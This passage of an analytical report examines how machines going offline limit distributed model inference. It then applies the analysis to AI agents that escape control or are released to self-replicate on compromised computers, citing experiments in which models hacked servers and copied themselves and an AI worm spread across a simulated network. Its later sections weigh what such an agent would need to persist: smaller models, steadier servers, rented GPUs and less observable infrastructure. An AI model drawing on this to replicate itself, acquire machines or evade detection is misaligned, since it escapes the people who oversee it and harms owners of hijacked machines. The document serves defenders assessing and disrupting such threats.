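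In their test on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens per second. The example's speed of one token per second is therefore plausible, if slightly optimistic, for a large model on scattered hardware.

Shortening the chain raises throughput more than eliminating churn would. Each token needs 11 transfers in a ten-stage chain and five in a four-stage chain. At 50 milliseconds per transfer, the shorter chain saves 0.3 seconds per token. If a token took one second in the ten-stage chain, throughput rises by about 43%. Eliminating churn in the ten-stage chain would raise it by only about 6%.

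*Parallax* reaches a similar conclusion. Its software favours few stages when assigning layers to machines and keeps each chain within one region, because an extra hop usually adds more time than the extra graphics card saves. The drawback is that machines in one region tend to leave on the same evenings.

### A whole model on each machine

The simplest way to avoid broken chains is to use a model small enough for one machine. The 8-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 8 GB with one byte per weight, and its cache for 50,000 tokens takes 6.6 GB, so both fit on a 24 GB card.

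With the same SETI@home sessions, a stream on one machine is interrupted every 4.62 hours, compared with every 28 minutes for the chain. Another machine can rebuild the cache from the text in about 45 seconds, at the computing speed assumed for the chain. Detecting the interruption takes another 10 seconds, so the stream is down 0.3% of the time. Sixteen enrolled machines give a 99% chance that at least one is usable, compared with 230 for the chain.

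The advantage is even clearer with many tasks, because 60 usable machines can work on 60 separate tasks and each departure stops only the work on that machine. *WWW.Serve* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built this way. Each provider runs a complete model service, can join or leave at any time, and can pass requests to others when it is busy.

Lin and Zhang also recommend starting with models that fit on one consumer graphics card. They list document summaries, data labelling and background tasks for agents among the suitable jobs, because these can tolerate delays of several seconds. They would still keep some stable machines in reserve for when home machines disconnect.

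A card with more memory can hold a larger model. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) tested a compressed model of about 70 billion parameters on one data-centre card with 48 GB. Handling ten requests at a time over 24 hours, the card completed all 36,740 and produced 108.8 tokens per second in total. At least 95% of the requests ran at more than 11 tokens per second, compared with about one token per second for the chain.

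The requests in that test averaged only about 530 input tokens and 256 output tokens. If the compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama used 40 GB of the card, the remaining 8 GB would hold an uncompressed cache for only about 24,000 tokens. An agent with a 50,000-token history would need a more compact cache or a second card.

Most home computers don't have 48 GB cards, and the largest open models need far more memory than that. Splitting a model across machines therefore makes sense mainly when a task needs a model too large for any available machine. A smaller model that can do the task will be faster and need far fewer computers.

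### Training runs with real and simulated churn

The best published tests of churn come from training, where machines also hold different layers of one model. In *Go With The Flow*, Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) used five graphics cards to simulate 18 nodes in six stages, with connections of 50 to 500 Mbit/s between simulated locations. Nodes had a fixed chance of crashing or rejoining in each round of training. They compared their method with SWARM, an earlier system that repeats the whole pass through the model after some failures.

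The table shows the average number of minutes per *microbatch*, a small group of training texts that moves through the stages together.

| Chance of crashing or rejoining per round | New method, equal nodes | SWARM, equal nodes | New method, mixed nodes | SWARM, mixed nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 1.26 | 2.45 | 4.53 |
| 20% | 1.17 | 1.76 | 3.47 | 5.36 |

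With equal nodes, a 10% chance of crashing in each round cut the new method's speed by 43%. A round took about six minutes, so sessions lasted around an hour. The first of the six stages ran on machines that never crashed, so only the other five could lose nodes. By the method used for the ten-stage chain, those five together would lose a node about every 12 minutes. With repairs of 106 seconds, that predicts a loss of 13%, less than a third of the loss Blagoev and colleagues measured.

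The difference probably comes mostly from lost capacity. In the simulation, each stage that could lose nodes had only about three, and all of them were busy. When one left, the others took on its share of the work until it came back. A single inference stream with six usable nodes per stage has plenty of spare capacity, but a busy inference system would be closer to the simulation. The 6% estimate is therefore too optimistic for a pool running near its limit.

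The simulation also made the optimistic assumption that every stage always had at least one working node. In the inference example, meeting this condition 99% of the time requires 230 machines.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested churn with real contributors by training a model with 8.6 billion parameters for 40 days on machines connected over the internet. After the run opened to the public, about 61 contributors' machines took part at a time, and there were 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Throughput stayed near 170,000 tokens per second apart from two temporary drops, one after a single stage lost many machines and the other when too few programs were sending work to the machines.

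This result looks much better than the simulation's, but the machines were also much steadier. The run was open to the public for about 34 days, so 607 departures imply an average stay of roughly three and a half days. That is close to the steadier SETI@home group's 90 hours and far from the 4.62 hours in the example. Contributors needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200 Mbit/s download connection. The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, so many were clearly not typical home PCs.

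Avraham and colleagues also used spare capacity to keep their run stable. They ran the first and last stages entirely on their own machines and kept four of their own in each middle stage. They deliberately gave the middle stages more machines than necessary, and the graphics cards there were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, partly because of slower connections. The run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a comparable data-centre system. Slow connections and uneven hardware contributed to that gap, along with churn.

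### Why training results transfer only partly

Training can continue when a machine leaves because many pieces of text are in progress at once. Agora had 745 programs sending work through the stages, each with one piece of text at a time. If a machine failed, the program using it could try another while the rest carried on. A single inference stream has to wait because it has no other text in progress.

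The machines in Agora kept nothing about a piece of text after processing it. The program that sent the work stored the activations and supplied them again when needed. Replacing an inference node, by contrast, means rebuilding its KV cache. Borzunov and colleagues found inference harder than fine-tuning for this reason. When a node failed during fine-tuning, their system could repeat the interrupted pass.

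Inference is easier than training in another respect, because a node can start work as soon as it has downloaded its weights. Training changes the weights constantly, so a new machine usually starts with an outdated copy. In Agora, such a machine spent its first 400 training steps catching up, which took about five and a half hours at the run's normal speed, and it processed no text during that time. A machine with 4.62-hour sessions would often leave before doing any useful work.

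Published tests of inference networks reveal much less about churn. The *Parallax* experiments used seven graphics cards in data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between machines. To show that the system could cope with changing membership, the researchers measured how long it took to plan a new layout, which was less than 9 milliseconds for 256 cards. They didn't measure throughput while machines were leaving. Borzunov and colleagues shut down random servers to check that the answers stayed correct, but measured recovery speed only in the four-card experiment.

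Jia and colleagues come closest to measuring recovery on machines with real owners, although their campus system moved whole jobs between machines instead of repairing chains. Over two months, it lost 66% less work than a standard scheduler that stopped and requeued jobs. Most of that gain didn't depend on timing saves precisely, since adjusting the save interval to current conditions reduced lost work by only 6.7% compared with a schedule that followed the time of day.

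Lin and Zhang tested BeeNet, a working network for complete models, with 32 requests on one day in October 2026, and all of them succeeded. But every response came from a group of machines with the same label, so the test doesn't measure uptime or show how independently owned home computers would perform.

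## What does churn mean for AI agents on compromised machines?

A person could deliberately release an AI agent that breaks into computers and runs on them, or an agent could escape its developer's control and spread on its own initiative. Either way, the agent needs enough working machines to run a model for as long as its tasks take. Most assessments focus on whether an agent has the skills to break in and copy itself, and much less on whether the machines would stay on.

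### What the assessments assume

METR's "rogue replication" threat model (2024) concerns agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) tests the skills involved: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of its developer's systems, installing the model elsewhere and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. On RepliBench, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts per task. But RepliBench scores each skill separately, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent could keep running on machines that come and go.

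In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that current systems could not combine such skills over long periods and in real environments. Soon afterwards, systems combined several of them in two laboratory experiments.

Air and colleagues asked open models to break into a server and install a working copy of themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, spread from its original server to three more in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Each target had a simple planted flaw and no defences. Every copy ran entirely on one server, so the experiment involved no chains. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable graphics processors that are also within the model's reach and vulnerable to its attacks.

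Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In seven days it reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on a simulated company network. The worm's model needs one processor with 80 GB of memory. Infected machines without one send their requests to a machine that has one, and switch to another if that machine becomes unavailable. This addresses churn directly, but the main runs didn't test what happens when infected machines go offline, because a shared pool of processors ran the model.

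The forum post *Defense Against The Super-Worms* predicts something closer to layer-sharded inference, in which a botnet pools its machines to run models of 405 billion parameters. It considers antivirus software removing some of the machines, but not owners switching them off. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, a model of that size would fill about 12 gaming graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. If the machines were available 26% of the time, like the largest SETI@home group, the botnet would need about 290 of them for a 99% chance that every part of the model was on at least one available machine.

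| Assessment | Where the model runs | How it treats the loss of machines |
|---|---|---|
| METR's threat model | On resources the agent acquires | Concerned with deliberate shutdown |
| RepliBench | On computers the agent obtains | Scores persistence as a separate skill |
| *Defense Against The Super-Worms* | Across many ordinary devices | Considers antivirus software, not owners' shutdowns |
| Air and colleagues | Whole, on each server | Considers detection by defenders |
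| Guan and colleagues | Whole, on one processor that serves other machines | Redirects requests, but the main runs didn't test real losses |

### What criminals have offered and done

*Mycelium Framework* (Morag, July 2026) describes an underground advertisement for what would be the first botnet sold as an AI service. The seller claims that the software sorts infected machines by their resources, such as graphics cards, local models and stolen access to commercial AI services, and sends each task to a suitable machine. It supposedly retries failed tasks and moves work to another machine when one fails.

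The evidence for this is one post of about 1,700 words. The seller provided no code or demonstration, and Morag's further searches found nothing else about the product. Morag considers the design technically credible because most of its parts have appeared in earlier malware, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it. Even as advertised, it routes tasks among complete models rather than splitting one model across machines.

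NadMesh, by contrast, is a botnet that researchers have observed spreading. According to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026), it prioritizes servers running AI software, including Ollama, a program for running open models. After breaking in, it collects cloud credentials and records which AI models and tools the server can use. XLab concluded that the attacker wants this access more than the machine itself. Datadog Security Labs' *N4D Mesh Controller* (2026) reports that the campaign was still active in August, on new infrastructure.

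XLab's analysis describes a central controller that hands out scanning tasks, and gives no sign that the infected machines run a model together. NadMesh therefore shows that criminals are interested in AI servers and can break into some. If the criminals used stolen credentials to run models in a data centre, it would hardly matter how often the infected machines went offline.

### Where churn is a serious barrier

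Churn is most damaging for the largest models. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB download is about 17 GB for each of its 93 layers, so a 24 GB gaming card could hold only one layer. A chain of 93 home PCs with average sessions of 4.62 hours would lose its first machine after three minutes on average. Reaching 99% coverage at 26% availability would take about 2,900 enrolled machines. If each repair took 106 seconds, as in the Llama example, a new chain would spend 37% of its time on repairs. Even if no machines left, network delays of 50 milliseconds per transfer would add 4.7 seconds to each token.

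The 70-billion-parameter Llama needs a smaller pool of machines. Split into ten stages, it needs 230, but compressing the weights and using two stages cuts that to about 36. Whether the pool is impractically large therefore depends on which model the agent has to run.

Long histories are another problem, because a ten-stage chain with 250,000 tokens of text loses between 29% and 54% of its time to churn. But an agent doesn't have to send the model its whole history. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested condenses its older observations and gives the model only the notes relevant to its current step. With 10,000 tokens per request, the Llama chain would lose 2% to 5% of its time. However, the agent may leave out something it needs later.

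### Ways around the problem

If replacements are ready when machines are lost, the 50,000-token example loses only 6% to 18% of its time. An operator could also look for steadier machines, but finding the 40 that would be enough for the ten-stage chain would mean watching about 940, all with suitable graphics cards. If only one infected PC in ten had such a card, the operator would need about 9,400 infected PCs. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but some infected PCs would probably lack a suitable card.

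A smaller model doesn't need a chain. At 4 bits per weight, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 GB and fits on one gaming card, so 16 enrolled machines would be enough for 99% coverage. Both of the 2026 experiments used models that ran whole on one machine, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't need to solve churn in a chain first.

Small models also have limits. The newsletter Import AI (2025) points out that most computers have neither a built-in language model nor a chip powerful enough to run one. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026), which tests small models as the decision-making part of malware, describes its results as weak. In the worm experiment, 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and two thirds of the failures came from faulty code or commands. But small models are catching up with larger ones. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B installed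 a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, the same rate as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4.

Servers would largely avoid the problem of owners switching machines off. XLab doesn't report how long NadMesh's infected servers stay online, so this estimate assumes that each is available 99% of the time and restarts once a month. The 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would fill eight typical servers, which would all be available at once 92% of the time. The first restart among them would come after almost four days on average, compared with three minutes for the 93 home PCs. With two servers per stage, all stages would be covered at once more than 99.9% of the time.

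But servers like these are expensive. Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100 accelerators at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 64 would cost $160 to $256 an hour, and their owner would probably notice if that much capacity went missing. A single A100, which is enough for the 27-billion-parameter model, costs only $1 to $2 an hour. An agent with money could rent one. It would then depend on one provider keeping its account open instead of on the habits of hundreds of PC owners.

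### Replacing the machines that leave

Even if a chain recovers from every interruption, the pool behind it will shrink unless new machines arrive. If the pool is to stay the same size,

pool size = arrivals per day × average host lifetime in days.

This relationship, known as Little's law, holds however irregular the individual lifetimes are. With 230 machines and the 91-day lifetime from SETI@home, the system needs about 2.5 new machines a day. Each must have a suitable graphics card, so the total number of new infections would have to be higher.

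Infected machines could last much longer or shorter than 91 days. If they dropped out only as fast as Conficker infections declined in the median country, one new machine every three or four days would be enough to replace them. But Conficker was doing very little by then, whereas a language model would keep the graphics card busy. Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's figure of a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the risk of detection stayed constant and infections were removed as soon as they were detected, the average lifetime would be about 14 days.

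Faster cleanup forces the operator to find more machines. If the operator can't, the pool shrinks and coverage falls much faster than the number of machines. The table assumes that 26% of the machines are usable at any given time and that the system spreads them evenly over the ten stages.

| Average host lifetime | New machines needed per day for a pool of 230 | Coverage if only 2.5 arrive per day |
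|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 2.5 | 99% |
| 45 days | 5 | 72% |
| 23 days | 10 | 14% |
| 14 days | 16 | 1% |

Halving the machines' average lifetime leaves the model usable most of the time, but halving it again makes the model nearly useless. Defenders can therefore stop a large model from running without cleaning every machine. Before relying on this, they would need to know that the operator couldn't add machines faster or switch to a smaller model.

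If a pool used its own model to find new machines, the model's speed would also limit how fast the pool could grow. Guan and colleagues report that their worm needed hundreds of model calls per target. If an attempt takes 300 calls of 200 tokens each, it would last almost 17 hours at one token per second. At the worm's success rates, about 39% of attempts would end with a running copy, so one request stream would add a machine every 43 hours on average.

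The 230-machine pool can serve about 15 streams at once, so it could add around eight machines a day. But only five of the 33 machines in the test network were meant to have suitable processors. If the agent attacked machines at random from a similar mix, it would gain only 1.3 useful machines a day, half of what it needs. It could gain more by seeking out machines with graphics cards, but the estimate also assumes that every target has an exploitable flaw, as in the experiment. Conventional malware wouldn't have this limit, because it can spread without waiting for a language model.

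A worm that runs a small model at full speed is harder to deprive of the machines it needs. In the experiment, it added an average of 2.9 machines a day. With average lifetimes of 14 days, that rate would support about 40 machines, more than the whole test network. Cutting the average lifetime to one day would leave about three. These figures are rough because how fast the worm spreads would depend on how many copies were running.

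### Removing machines together

A pool can absorb many departures if they are spread out. When machines last 91 days on average, the 230-machine pool loses 115 of them over six and a half weeks, but coverage stays at 99% because new ones keep arriving.

If defenders remove 115 random machines on the same day, a working ten-machine chain has only a one in 1,000 chance of surviving, and coverage drops to about 66%. If new machines still arrive at 2.5 a day, the pool takes nearly three months to return to 95% coverage. Delaying removals for a coordinated operation, however, leaves the owners of machines already found exposed for longer. Coordinated removal has the clearest advantage when one action can reach many machines at once, such as an antivirus update or a block by an internet provider.

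Removing every copy of one stage would have a larger but shorter effect. In the example, 23 machines hold each stage, and removing all 23 would stop the model completely. Removing 23 machines at random would lower coverage only to about 98%. Another machine could take over the missing stage if it could still get the weights, which would take about five minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. Open weights are publicly available, so the model probably wouldn't be stopped for long.

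Some systems have machines that are much harder to replace. In Guan and colleagues' worm, copies on machines without suitable processors can't run the model. If defenders cleaned the five machines in the test network meant to have such processors and blocked access to any outside ones, the remaining copies would have no model to call. Guan and colleagues' argument that no subset of infected machines is essential, because the surviving copies carry on, is therefore not quite right. NadMesh's machines receive most of their work from a central controller, so taking over that controller would disrupt the whole botnet, though the move to new infrastructure suggests that its operators could rebuild.

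Removal also has to be permanent. In the worm's design, surviving copies can attack a cleaned machine again. Unless the owner has also fixed the flaw, the cleanup may do little more than interrupt the worm's use of the machine for a long time.

### Finding the machines

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control, assumes that such a system would need infrastructure they can observe. It warns that an agent able to run on very little infrastructure would leave much less to detect. A pool of 230 home PCs leaves much more, because the machines must exchange activations for every token and keep weights loaded on their graphics cards. One PC running a small model would send far less traffic. Churn and the risk of detection therefore both give an attacker reason to prefer fewer, better machines.

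On work computers, defenders can also look for the software itself. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a detector for AI agents and local models that an organisation hasn't approved. One node in a chain wouldn't look like an agent, because it only runs its layers and passes on the results. But the detector also reports programs that load the software for running a model. The tests used artificial agents made deliberately easy to see, so they don't show how well the detector would find malware that tried to hide.

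Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors and new inference programs as signs of a self-replicating agent. Any of these would stand out on an office PC, but they are part of normal work on an AI server, so the machines with the least churn may also be the ones where defenders take longest to notice an intruder.
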